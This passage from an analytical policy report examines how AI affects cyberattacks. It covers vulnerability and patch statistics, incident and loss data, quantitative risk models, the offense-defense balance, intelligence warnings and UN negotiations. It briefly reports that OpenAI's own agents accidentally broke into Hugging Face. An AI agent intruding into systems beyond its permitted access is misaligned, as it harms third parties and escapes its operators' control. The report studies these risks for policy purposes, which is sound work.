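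So far, attackers do not seem to favour flaws that AI found. They had exploited 14 of Garrity's 1,061 flaws, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. VulnCheck later found that they had exploited 2 of the 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic. At a rate of 1.4%, there would be about six, and chance would produce two or fewer about one time in twenty. Many of these flaws are also recent, so attackers may still exploit them.

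### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Discovery helps the hospital only if somebody fixes the flaw and the hospital installs the fix. The best public data on this come from Project Glasswing, the initiative through which Anthropic uses Mythos Preview and other models to secure important software. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws it has reported, or plans to report, in open-source programs, which anyone can inspect and which volunteers often maintain. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives VulnCheck's breakdown of the ledger as of 2 November:

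| Status | Entries |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

The dashboard that Anthropic (2026) publishes alongside the ledger counts 629 patched flaws out of 5,087 reported, or 12%. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the 217 fixes with Anthropic's total of 37,966 findings, which gives a repair rate of about 0.6%. This comparison is too harsh because most of the findings are candidates that no person has checked, and some of them will turn out not to be flaws. According to Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026), the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered Anthropic's report, while the 217 are only those with the status "fixed" in the ledger.

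Even at a patch rate of 12%, almost 4,500 reported flaws remain unpatched. Many of the reports are only weeks old, since Anthropic added 4,613 entries to the ledger between early September and early November. But the number marked as fixed rose by just 15 in that time, even though maintainers already had more than two thousand older entries to work on.

One cause of the delay is the time people need to check what AI finds. Anthropic said in October that it had reviewed about 6,000 of its 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities by hand. It now also sends unchecked reports to maintainers who ask for them, which leaves the checking to people who may have less time for it. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer program curl, had assessed 25 such reports by early November. He judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and that the other six were of low severity.

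Stenberg's figure and Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of findings are real cover different reports, so they do not necessarily conflict. Anthropic's rate applies to 6,376 findings that outside security firms checked, and it includes bugs that were already known or that the maintainer sees no need to fix. Stenberg's reports had not gone through that check. In an analysis that Cornelißen cites, Claude also rated findings as more severe than maintainers did, with 91.5% rated high or critical by Claude and 51.3% by maintainers.

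Anthropic has been much quicker to repair its own systems. It says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in them (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026). The numbers are not directly comparable, because an internal issue may be much simpler than a flaw in a widely used program. Still, a company can order its staff to fix what its model finds, while nobody can order the volunteers who maintain open-source code to do the same. Paying people to check and repair that code might therefore protect the hospital more than another round of scanning.

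Maintainers will soon face more pressure. From January 2027, Anthropic plans to apply a 30-day disclosure period to the more serious flaws, according to EconoTimes. The deadline may speed up repairs, but it would also make public any flaw still unpatched after 30 days. Neither of Anthropic's counts measures whether users have installed the patches.

### Incidents

Incident statistics measure harm more directly than counts of flaws do, but they are less consistent. National agencies compile them from reports that organisations must or choose to file, and security firms compile them from data on their customers. The agencies' definitions of an incident range from a failed attempt to the closure of a hospital's emergency department.

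According to Euronews, the November 2026 edition of the yearly threat assessment from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, warns of industrialised attacks and faster exploitation, but also finds that AI creates opportunities for better defence. The warning about speed is consistent with the trend in VulnCheck's and Recorded Future's figures. Like those figures, and for the same reasons, it doesn't establish that AI is the cause.

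The totals in such assessments depend heavily on minor incidents. The *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025*, the previous edition, covered 4,875 incidents, about 77% of which were denial-of-service attacks, in which attackers flood a website with traffic to make it unavailable. Political activists carried out most of these, and few of their attacks caused any disruption. If such attacks fell by 20% and ransomware attacks on hospitals doubled, the total could fall while the harm rose. Governments would learn more from separate series for each type of attack and victim.

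Many victims never report attacks. In 2022 the FBI secretly gained access to the systems of the Hive ransomware group, compared the group's victims with the reports police had received, and found that only about a fifth had reported. Underreporting can rarely be measured this way, and other groups' victims may behave differently. If a new law raised the share of victims who report from 20% to 30%, the official count would rise by half even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

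Poorer countries have even less data. Many lack an agency that collects reports, and security firms see less there because they have fewer paying customers. If one country records a fifth of its incidents and another records a twentieth, the first will appear to suffer four times as many even if the true numbers are equal. International totals therefore mostly reflect what happens in rich countries. This is a serious weakness in a UN debate, particularly if AI translation helps criminals reach people in languages they used to ignore, because that effect might first appear in the countries with the fewest records.

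### Financial losses

Estimates of losses come mainly from police, insurers and surveys of companies. Police totals include only the crimes that victims report. Insurers know only about their policyholders' losses, and small organisations often have no cover. Surveys can include costs that police and insurers do not record, such as lost business, but the answers are partly guesses.

The best-known survey is IBM's annual *Cost of a Data Breach Report*. Its 2025 edition covered 600 organisations and put the average cost of a breach at $4.44 million, down from $4.88 million the year before. The survey does not measure the number of breaches, and only organisations that know about a breach can take part, so the fall does not show that AI was doing no damage.

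AI can lower the average cost of a breach while raising total losses. For example, 100 breaches at $5 million each would cost $500 million in total. If AI then enabled less skilled criminals to carry out another 100 breaches, mostly of small firms, at $1 million each, the average cost would drop to $3 million, but the total would rise to $600 million.

Totals have a different problem because a few huge cases dominate them. If a country normally loses $1 billion a year and one attack on a large manufacturer costs another $1 billion, losses double, even if AI had nothing to do with the attack. The next year, losses might halve even though thousands of smaller victims are worse off. The number of victims who lose more than a fixed amount, such as $100,000, would be a steadier measure of whether AI is spreading harm more widely.

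### Old weaknesses

Some experts think that the focus on AI distracts from more ordinary problems. In *Europe faces faster cyberattacks than ever*, published by the London think tank Chatham House, Hakmeh (2026) accepts that attacks on Europe are becoming more frequent and damaging and that AI has made it easier for attackers to get started. She argues that most attacks still exploit old, familiar weaknesses, and that many of the solutions have long been known.

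Other data support her description. Cisco Talos' *Patch, Track, Repeat* attributes about 10,000 of the 48,196 flaws recorded as CVEs in 2025 to a few types of mistake that programmers have known about for decades. There is also little sign of a wave of attacks using zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before the maker knows about them. Google counted 100 exploited zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Google reveals huge number of zero-days patched in 2025*. It says the 2026 increase in exploitation comes from attackers quickly turning high-risk flaws into working attacks, "rather than a flood of new zero-days".

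However, AI can make old weaknesses cheaper to exploit. Google's researchers think attackers may be using it to analyse patches and public announcements, which speeds up attacks on organisations that have not yet updated. Suppose that breaking into a small clinic through an unpatched program costs a criminal $500 in time and brings in $400 on average. The attack loses money, but if AI cuts the cost to $100, it becomes profitable, as do attacks on every similar clinic. These attacks would still use an old weakness, so statistics on the types of weakness exploited would not change.

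Hakmeh's argument is therefore good advice on defence but weak evidence that AI matters little. The disagreement matters mainly for rules on AI models. If criminals could already exploit old weaknesses profitably without AI, restricting models would not help the clinic much, but if AI makes the attack profitable, restrictions might prevent it as long as criminals lack an equally good substitute.

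### What a causal estimate would need

To find out how many attacks AI caused, researchers would have to estimate how many would have happened without it. None of the series above provides that estimate by itself, but three methods can bring researchers closer to one.

A comparison group could consist of incidents that AI is unlikely to affect, such as data lost with stolen laptops. If reports of stolen laptops rise by 10% and reports of network break-ins rise by 40%, better reporting could explain a 10% rise in both. The remaining rise in break-ins would be about 27% (1.40 ÷ 1.10 = 1.27). AI might account for some or all of that, but so might anything else that affects only break-ins, such as a new ransomware group.

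When access to a model is staggered, researchers could also compare break-ins at organisations that have it with break-ins at those still waiting. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations and later to 150 more. Suppose that break-ins fell from 40 to 36 among the early users and rose from 40 to 48 among those still waiting. If the early users' break-ins would otherwise also have risen to 48, access prevented 12 of them, or a quarter. But Anthropic chose the early users for their importance, so the groups may have differed from the start. Attackers may also have moved on to the organisations that were waiting, which would exaggerate the benefit. Deciding the order by lottery would address the differences between the groups, but not the shift in attacks.

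This design is much harder to apply to attackers. Nobody has a list of criminals waiting for access, and a new open-weight model becomes available to all of them on the same day.

That leaves a break in the trend, a sudden change soon after an important model comes out. Short series with small numbers are bad at revealing one. CISA added about 20 exploited flaws a month to its list in 2025. If the monthly rate goes from $\lambda_1$ to $\lambda_2$ and the events are independent, then the number of months of data needed both before and after the change, at 80% power and 5% significance, is approximately

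$$n = \frac{7.84 \, (\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)}{(\lambda_2 - \lambda_1)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (20 + 24)}{4^2} \approx 22$$

It would thus take almost two years to confirm a 20% increase, by which time attackers would probably be using much stronger models. Confirming it with VulnCheck's list, which had about 74 additions a month in 2025, would take only six months, but the list draws on a changing set of sources, so a break in the trend might come from a new source. Several strong models also came out between April and July 2026, while the number of recorded flaws was rising sharply, so even a clear break in those months could not be attributed to one model, or to AI alone.

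## Risk models, forecasts and expert judgement

Since nobody can count the attacks that AI causes, analysts estimate their effect with models. Most of these models start from the same equation:

$$\text{expected harm} = \text{attempts} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{loss per success}$$

Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year to break into a country's hospitals and clinics, 2% of them succeed, and each success costs $0.5 million. That makes 200 successful attacks and $100 million of expected harm. If AI then doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 3%, while the average loss falls to $0.4 million because more of the victims are small, there would be 600 successful attacks and $240 million of expected harm. Harm would rise by 140% even though the average successful attack does less damage.

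Governments rarely know the inputs this well. Suppose AI could multiply the number of attempts by between 1 and 10, and the success rate by between 0.5 (if defenders gain more from AI) and 2. If the loss per success stayed the same, harm could be anywhere from half to 20 times the baseline, or from $50 million to $2 billion.

Either extreme requires both inputs to be extreme at once. Analysts therefore often use Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values from each range thousands of times and shows the spread of the results. If the two inputs vary independently and each is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, 80% of the results fall between 1.1 and 9 times the baseline. But an AI model that makes attacks more successful would probably also attract more attackers. If the inputs are perfectly correlated, the 80% range widens to between 0.7 and 14 times the baseline, so the first range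 is narrower only because it assumes independence.

The data are weakest on how often attacks happen. *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026) notes that researchers have widely studied the cost of cyber incidents, but estimates of their likelihood remain largely qualitative. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) tried to count AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms and found no public source with complete data.

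The equation is more reliable for comparing measures than for estimating total harm. A measure that prevents a tenth of all attempts reduces harm by a tenth, whatever the baseline. But whether it is worth $20 million a year depends on the baseline, because it would prevent $5 million in harm if the annual total were $50 million and $200 million if the total were $2 billion.

### Bayesian networks

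The equation treats each input as a single number, but the chance of success depends on the attacker's tools, the defender's precautions and much else. Jackson and colleagues, writing for the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, propose modelling these relationships with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, called nodes, joined by arrows that show which influence which. In their phishing example, the final node is whether an employee opens a malicious email. They do not fit probabilities to the network, so the numbers below are invented.

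The analyst first chooses the nodes. In a minimal version, two nodes influence whether a hospital employee opens an AI-written email: whether the email is as convincing as an expert's, and whether the hospital has a good email filter. The analyst then needs a probability for each of these, say 30% for an expert-quality email and 60% for a good filter, and a table for the outcome:

| Chance that the employee opens the email | Good filter | Weak filter |
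|---|---|---|
| Expert-quality email | 10% | 40% |
| Ordinary email | 3% | 12% |

Weighting the four cells by how likely they are gives an overall chance of 11%.

The probabilities can come from tests of AI models, incident records, academic studies or experts. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's estimate as a small set of data, with a size that reflects the expert's confidence. An estimate of 30% with a weight of 20 counts as 6 expert-quality emails out of 20. If researchers then examine 80 real AI-written emails and judge 48 of them to be of expert quality, the new estimate is 54 out of 100, or 54%. In the network, this change raises the chance that the employee opens the email from 11% to 15%.

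The weight given to the expert's estimate matters as much as the estimate itself. If the analyst had given it a weight of 720, the same 80 emails would have raised the estimate only to 33%, and the final figure would hardly have changed. So an overconfident expert can make a network slow to respond to new evidence.

Setting a threshold requires deciding which outcomes are unacceptable. Jackson and colleagues suggest dividing the final node into states such as low, medium, high and intolerable. If a government had set its limit at 12%, the new evidence would put the risk over it. The network can also show what would bring the risk back down, such as raising the share of hospitals with good filters from 60% to 80%, which would return the chance to 11%. But no network can determine where the limit should be, which the white paper calls "a societal, not statistical, challenge".

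This would improve on the thresholds that AI developers use now, most of which have no probabilities and rely on words like "meaningful" and "significant". A few developers have used numbers. The AI company Magic set its threshold at a tenfold reduction in the cost of certain attacks, and an early version of OpenAI's framework referred to a doubling of productivity on key cyber tasks, a figure OpenAI later dropped.

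The tables are hard to fill in because, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge, there is no standard method for turning a test result into a probability. If a model finishes AISI's test range in six of ten attempts, an analyst still has to guess what that implies for a hospital. A network lets others see and dispute the guess, but does not make it more accurate.

### Putting numbers on the networks

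In December 2025, a month before the Berkeley white paper, a team led by the non-profit SaferAI published networks with numerical values. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* covers nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model calculates the number of attempts per year from the number of attackers and how many attempts each makes. It calculates the chance that an attempt succeeds from the chances of completing each step of the attack, since every step must succeed.

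The team first estimated each input for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. It then asked experts how the inputs would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. The team approached 43 cyber security experts, nine of whom took part. Each gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. The experts then discussed their answers and estimated again.

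One scenario, ransomware against small firms, required 50 such estimates from each expert. For the other eight scenarios, the team simulated experts with five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, each told to answer as a different kind of specialist.

In seven of the nine scenarios, AI with late-2025 capabilities raised the expected harm, with the largest increase for phishing. No single input drove the increase across all scenarios, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. The team recommends against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

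The simulated experts are a good reason for that caution. On the ransomware scenario, which both groups estimated, their probabilities differed from the human experts' by only 6% on average. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as large. Eight of the nine results therefore rely on simulated experts that gave much lower figures than people in the one direct comparison, though the people were not necessarily right.

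The simulated experts' estimates also implied, oddly, that AI reduced the harm from top-level espionage and from ransomware against large firms. SaferAI attributes this partly to their belief that current tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to how they expressed uncertainty. Suppose a successful attack costs $1 million nine times in ten and $20 million otherwise, for an average of $2.9 million. An estimator who thinks AI makes the typical attack slightly worse might give a narrow range around $1.2 million. That range leaves out the rare $20 million attack, so the estimated average falls by more than half.

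Google DeepMind's framework, by Rodriguez and colleagues, uses real cases of attempted AI misuse to choose typical attacks, then identifies the stages where AI could most reduce the time and money an attacker needs. It does not estimate total harm. Testers can measure time and money more easily than they can count criminals, but savings do not translate directly into harm. If an attempt costs $250 instead of $1,000, a group with a fixed budget can make four times as many attempts, or make as many as before and keep the difference. To estimate harm from the savings, a government would need to know which option such groups usually choose.

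### What became of these models

Later work has extended SaferAI's approach more than it has tested it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses the same harm equation to compare AI companies' thresholds. It uses SaferAI's probabilities for the steps of a ransomware attack as placeholders, and shows that varying two of them within plausible ranges moves the chance that the whole attack succeeds from about 5% to about 12%.

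Cybench, one of the two benchmarks behind SaferAI's estimates, was dropped because the best models had nearly solved it. SaferAI had modelled a future in which AI could reliably solve every task on both benchmarks. Within months, Mythos Preview reached that level on Cybench by completing the whole set. The other benchmark, BountyBench, uses real software flaws and was still far from solved in July 2026. SaferAI's ransomware estimates could now be compared with what small firms suffered in 2026, but a mismatch would be hard to interpret because SaferAI assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to AI and that defenders do not respond.

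In an illustrative calculation, Anterola and colleagues find that a model as capable as Mythos Preview would cause an additional $67.9 billion of harm a year if it were publicly available. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI for 2024 totalled $16.6 billion, so the choice of baseline alone could change the result about thirtyfold. The other inputs are the authors' own assumptions.

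About 73% of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing, payment fraud and common malicious software. Defenders also use AI against these crimes, but the calculation leaves out what they gain from it. If defensive AI prevented half of the extra harm from these crimes, the total would fall to $43.1 billion. Preventing all of it would still leave about $18 billion. But the 73% share is an assumption, because the baseline figures for each type of attack were chosen to add up to $500 billion.

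The calculation is most useful for setting a target for access controls. To keep the extra harm below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public service would give them. An official considering a scheme that limits access to vetted users could therefore ask the developer for evidence that the scheme would stop at least 98% of the misuse, including misuse through stolen accounts.

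Their proposed trigger for extra safeguards does not depend on these dollar figures. It applies when a model's rate of completing AISI's range The Last Ones is "distinguishable from zero", meaning that the confidence interval's lower end is above zero. This rule is meant to prevent a single lucky run from setting off the trigger, but it fails to do so. With the exact confidence interval they specify, the lower end is above zero whenever a model succeeds at least once. A model with a true success rate of 5% would set off the trigger in 40% of ten-run tests and in over 99% of hundred-run tests, so whoever chooses the number of runs largely decides the outcome. Requiring the lower end to exceed a fixed rate, such as 5%, would solve this.

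### Which side gains

The models above mostly hold defence constant. A separate line of research asks how the balance shifts when attackers and defenders both improve.

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that growing investment by both sides can favour attackers at first and defenders later. Searching for software flaws is one of their main examples. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side has the same chance of finding any one of them. If both search only a little, they mostly find different flaws, so the attacker can use almost everything it finds. Once both have searched thoroughly, the defender has also found most of the flaws the attacker found.

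That reasoning assumes that defenders fix the flaws they find. The table compares a repair rate of 100% with one of 12%, the share of flaws reported through Anthropic's Project Glasswing that maintainers had patched by early November.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws the attacker can use if defenders fix all they find | Flaws the attacker can use if defenders fix 12% |
|---|---|---|
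| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 47 |
| 90% | 9 | 80 |

If defenders fix every flaw they find, the attacker does worst when both sides search either very little or very thoroughly. If they fix only 12%, more searching always helps the attacker. In this simple model, more searching never starts to hurt the attacker if defenders fix less than half of what they find. The conclusion therefore depends on the share of discovered flaws that defenders fix before anyone exploits them, which can be measured. The Glasswing figure would have to rise a long way before more searching could hurt the attacker.

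*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) models the race between exploits and patches. It finds that automatically writing exploits helps attackers more than automatically writing patches helps defenders, and that installing patches faster could matter more than either. In a hypothetical case, a supplier releases a patch 10 days after a flaw becomes public, a hospital installs it 60 days later, and attackers have an exploit by day 30, so the hospital is exposed for 40 days. If AI writes the patch in one day, the exposure falls to 31 days. If AI instead writes the exploit by day 5, the exposure rises to 65 days. If the hospital instead halves its installation time, the exposure falls to 10 days. Governments should therefore measure how long organisations take to install patches, which they can influence without restricting any AI model.

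In *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the US think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Withers (2025) accepts that AI has so far helped defenders on balance, because it lets them watch large networks and respond quickly. He gives three reasons why this might change.

One concern, raised by Withers, is the cost of running the best models. Ordinary security software costs little to run on one more machine, but a leading AI model costs money every time it runs. If a thorough check costs $200 per system, a company with 1,000 systems must pay $200,000 to check them all, while an attacker can pick ten and pay $2,000. Whether this matters depends on how much more an expensive search finds than a cheap one. In AISI's range tests, more computing power kept bringing further progress, which supports Withers's concern. But he also notes that the price of any given level of AI ability has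 fallen at least tenfold a year. One expensive check of a widely used program can also protect everyone who uses it, provided they install the fix.

Withers also worries about attacks that need no human operators. Sophisticated operations have taken months to prepare, which he thinks helps explain why cyberattacks played only a modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. If AI removed that delay, states could time attacks to support military action, and both sides might act faster than their diplomats could. The relevant measure is how many hours of skilled human work an attack still needs. That number has fallen since he wrote, at least on test networks, where GPT-6.2 Astra needed no human help.

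His third reason is that attackers can use unreliable tools sooner, because errors do them less harm. A criminal whose AI agent crashes a victim's server has lost one target, while a hospital whose defensive agent shuts down the wrong server may have to cancel operations. Measuring this advantage would require data on how often defensive agents make errors in real networks and the harm each error causes. If error rates fell far enough, hospitals could let agents act without waiting for approval, and the advantage would shrink.

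These arguments are compatible. Defenders could gain in the long run, as Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument allows, and still suffer badly for several years while vulnerabilities are found faster than they are fixed. A large software company that can update its products overnight might already be past the turning point, while a hospital that takes three months to install patches is not.

### The warning of June 2026

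Intelligence agencies also make forecasts, usually without publishing a model. In June 2026, the Five Eyes agencies warned that an AI cyber threat was "months, not years" away (Euronews, *AI cyber threat is 'months, not years' away, Western intelligence agencies warn*, 2026). The warning followed a US decision to lock down Anthropic's AI models.

The agencies could have reached the same forecast from public evidence alone, such as AISI's range results from April and its estimate of how fast task horizons were growing. If they relied mainly on such tests, their warning adds authority but little new evidence. Secret intelligence about what attackers were preparing would add more evidence, but outsiders could not check it. A government outside the alliance would want to know which kind of evidence the agencies relied on before changing its policy.

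Part of the forecast has come true. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July and the stronger Astra models later in the year. The break-in at Hugging Face also happened in July, but it was an accident. VulnCheck's count of exploited flaws has grown faster since then, which is consistent with the warning but does not show that AI caused the increase.

The agencies were right within six months if the threat they meant was powerful models reaching the public, but the evidence is still unclear if they meant a large rise in successful attacks. A warning with a probability, a deadline and a measure would avoid this ambiguity, for example a 70% chance that ransomware closes at least twice as many hospital emergency departments in 2027 as in 2025.

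### Scoring the experts

A common way to score such a forecast is the Brier score, which squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. One can also check calibration, meaning whether events that an expert calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. This takes many forecasts, because even a perfectly calibrated expert who makes 20 forecasts at 70% could easily see anywhere from 10 to 18 of them come true.

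SaferAI's team could not score its experts this way, because nobody has observed the quantities they estimated. It checked instead whether each expert gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as someone who took the disagreement seriously should. The correlation averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts, so some were much better than others at recognising that they might be wrong. But the measure rewards agreement with the group, and the whole group could be mistaken.

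Most published expert judgements on AI and cyber attacks are too vague to score. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) reports on a meeting of about 50 experts in July 2025. They broadly agreed that attackers' adoption of AI had been "incremental, not transformative", mainly because old methods still worked and paid well. That was a reasonable description at the time, and the University of Edinburgh's later finding that criminals got little benefit from AI supports it. Some also predicted that AI would let defenders fix flaws too quickly for attackers to keep up, so attackers would turn to deceiving people instead. So far, defenders have become much faster at finding flaws but not at fixing them, and attackers are exploiting more flaws than before. The prediction had no date, so it may still come true.

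A few forecasts are precise enough to check. Jackson and colleagues recall that in Lohn and Jackson's 2022 models, AI matched human experts at phishing, with a click rate of 30%, only under optimistic assumptions about AI progress. Two years later, AI matched experts in a trial by Heiding and colleagues, with a click rate of 54%. This suggests that the models underestimated AI, although AI did not match experts in the larger German trial.

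The best calibration data for cyber questions concern software flaws. Anyone can check FIRST's yearly forecasts of the number of new CVEs, and the one from mid-2026 proved far too low. FIRST also runs the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit each recorded flaw in the next 30 days. Researchers can check those probabilities thoroughly because there are tens of thousands of flaws a year and each estimate can be compared with the outcome after a month.

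A good record on such questions is only partial evidence that a forecaster can judge AI's effect on hospitals. Forecasters can predict which flaws attackers will exploit next month largely from patterns that have held for years, but to judge the effect of a new AI model they have to predict how those patterns will change. They could build a more relevant record by predicting intermediate results that arrive within a year, such as when an open-weight model will first complete a given AISI range on most attempts, or what share of Glasswing's reported flaws maintainers will have patched by a fixed date. When governments ask about harms that take longer to appear, they could then give more weight to the forecasters who did best.

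## What the record of negotiations shows

The clearest delays in the UN's 2026 talks on cyber security came from disputes over procedure. The effects of missing evidence about AI are harder to document. Mandates list the subjects a forum may discuss, and transcripts record what governments said, but neither usually shows why negotiators chose a particular policy or wording, so explanations of their motives are inferences.

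### Three mandates and the question between them

The UN divides the subject among three bodies. The Global Mechanism deals with how states behave towards each other in cyberspace. It succeeded a series of temporary groups that began in 2004, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026). Digital Watch's *First substantive session of the UN Global Mechanism on cybersecurity* (2026) lists its five areas of work: threats, voluntary norms, international law, confidence-building and help for countries that lack expertise. Governments have agreed on 11 norms, including one against attacking each other's critical infrastructure, such as hospitals. The norms set expectations for states but place no obligations on AI companies.

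The Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can discuss AI companies, but the General Assembly limited both to "the non-military domain", according to the Panel's *Preliminary Report*. In practice, the Dialogue avoided security even more than this limit required. At a roundtable that France and the Paris Peace Forum held during the Mechanism's July plenary, Giacomo Persi Paoli of UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, said the Dialogue had not wanted to touch the word "security", "not even with a very long pole" (transcript in United Nations, *Navigating the Challenges of AI in Cyberspace*). The digital rights group Access Now said the side session it organised outside the official programme was the only session in Geneva that explicitly linked AI and cyber security.

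The mandate does not seem to require that much caution. A criminal ransomware attack on a hospital is not a military matter, so the Dialogue could discuss it. Persi Paoli said only that the reasons for avoiding security were ones "we all understand". Governments may have wanted to keep disputes from the cyber talks out of a new forum.

The Panel said more about cyber risk. Its list of example evidence gaps omits cyber attacks, but its chapter on security discusses the cyber abilities of leading models at length. On CyberGym, a test in which AI agents reproduce known flaws in real software, the success rate rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in a year. The Panel also reports that models found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg. It concludes that such developments "expose current gaps in international governance frameworks".

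That passage is mostly about capability, with little on how much attackers gain or what harm follows. For the discoveries, the Panel cites Anthropic and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and used Anthropic's model. The UN's scientific body therefore relied on an AI developer and one of its partners for its main cyber examples.

Suppose hackers working for a state use a commercial AI model to break into a hospital abroad. The Global Mechanism can discuss whether the state broke a norm. The Dialogue can discuss what safeguards developers should have, but if the hackers are soldiers, their operation is outside its mandate and the Panel's. No UN body is responsible for assessing how much the model added to the attack, or what its developer owes the hospital. This is an inference from the mandates, but participants at the roundtable noticed the same problem. One pointed out that the norms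 apply to states, while states struggle to regulate the companies whose models pose the threat.

The break-in at Hugging Face is even harder to classify, because no state ordered it. The closest of the agreed norms asks a state not to let anyone commit internationally wrongful acts from its territory if it knows about them, but this norm probably does not apply. OpenAI took a week to discover that its own agents were responsible, so the US government could hardly have knowingly allowed the intrusion. It is also doubtful that a company's accident counts as an internationally wrongful act.

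Participants at the roundtable suggested ways to fill the gap. Persi Paoli described UNIDIR's work with governments and companies on what responsible industry behaviour means for military AI, and thought it could extend to cyber security. Clara Chappaz, France's ambassador for digital affairs and AI, pointed to the Pall Mall Process, a French-British initiative on commercial hacking tools. France told the plenary that negotiations on guidelines for companies that sell such tools would begin that week, according to the transcript of the third meeting, the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026).

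The Pall Mall example may not transfer well to widely sold AI products. A company that sells hacking tools to 50 government agencies can investigate each buyer and ask what the tool is for, but a company that sells a programming assistant to millions of people cannot, and most of its customers have no interest in hacking. The guidelines could be more useful as a model for programmes that give selected organisations access to the strongest cyber models.

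Governments could also use the Panel without changing its mandate. It can issue briefs on single topics and says it is ready to take on new tasks from member states. The topics it has announced include child safety and the environment, but it can add others. Its mandate would allow a brief on criminals' use of AI in cyber attacks, but not one on military hackers.

### What governments said about AI

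Many delegations raised AI at the July plenary, and their positions differ on more than whether they favor regulation. The table draws mainly on transcripts of the second and third meetings, both titled *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (United Nations, 2026). The transcripts are automatic and are not official records.

| Government | On the threat | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|
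| United States | Did not mention AI in its statement on threats | States to follow the 11 agreed norms, with no new binding agreement |
| Russia | Technology companies, including AI developers, work for armed forces and intelligence agencies | Legally binding agreements, and cyber exercises run by the UN |
| China | AI makes cyber attacks and conflict between countries more likely | Guardrails for the most advanced models, and topics chosen by consensus |
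| France | AI speeds up attacks but has not yet fundamentally changed them | More work on how the existing norms apply |
| Singapore | AI is fundamentally changing cyber operations | A common understanding of the risks, and shared advice on preparing for them |
| Türkiye | Criminals and terrorists could gain abilities that only a few actors had | Shared risk assessments, and voluntary norms for developing and deploying strong models |
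| Switzerland | AI makes attacks faster and overwhelms people who maintain software | No new norms specific to AI |
| Algeria | The digital divide could become a "security divide" | Coordinated action that strengthens cooperation and protects sovereignty |

*Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account by the Russian information security association NAIIS, describes Russia's demands. *China’s Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, sets out China's view of the threat. The ministry also published separate remarks in which a Chinese official called for guardrails.

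France and Singapore disagree about how much AI has changed cyberattacks, but they asked for similar things. The US and Russia disagree about whether to have a binding treaty, and neither based its case on evidence about AI. The US argued that a binding agreement is impossible while some members are attacking others, and Russia demanded one on information security in general. At least among these governments, views about AI's effects do not explain the main division over policy, though delegates may have had reasons they did not give in public.

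The US delegate also warned against "searching for gaps that do not exist". The remark was about gaps in the agreed rules, not in the evidence on AI. The US did not mention AI at the plenary, but that does not mean it sees no danger. Canada reminded delegates that the US had signed a joint warning about frontier models with its Five Eyes partners.

Türkiye made the most detailed proposals on AI. It suggested shared risk assessments, voluntary norms, rules on access to the most sensitive capabilities, organised sharing of information about AI-enabled incidents, and closer links with other work on AI governance. Later in the same meeting, Estonia said the Mechanism should examine how AI changes the threat but should not negotiate rules on AI governance. New Zealand took a similar view. Brazil, by contrast, wanted the Mechanism to take over discussions now held in smaller groups outside the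 UN, including those on AI and cyber security.

Governments with otherwise different views supported sharing evidence. Brazil backed agreed terminology and a common repository of threats. Serbia wanted to discuss threats on the basis of facts and shared evidence, and Chile observed that much of the necessary information is held outside governments. At the roundtable, Access Now proposed that the Scientific Panel help standardise how organisations collect data on threats, because civil society groups usually record incidents in whatever form they find them.

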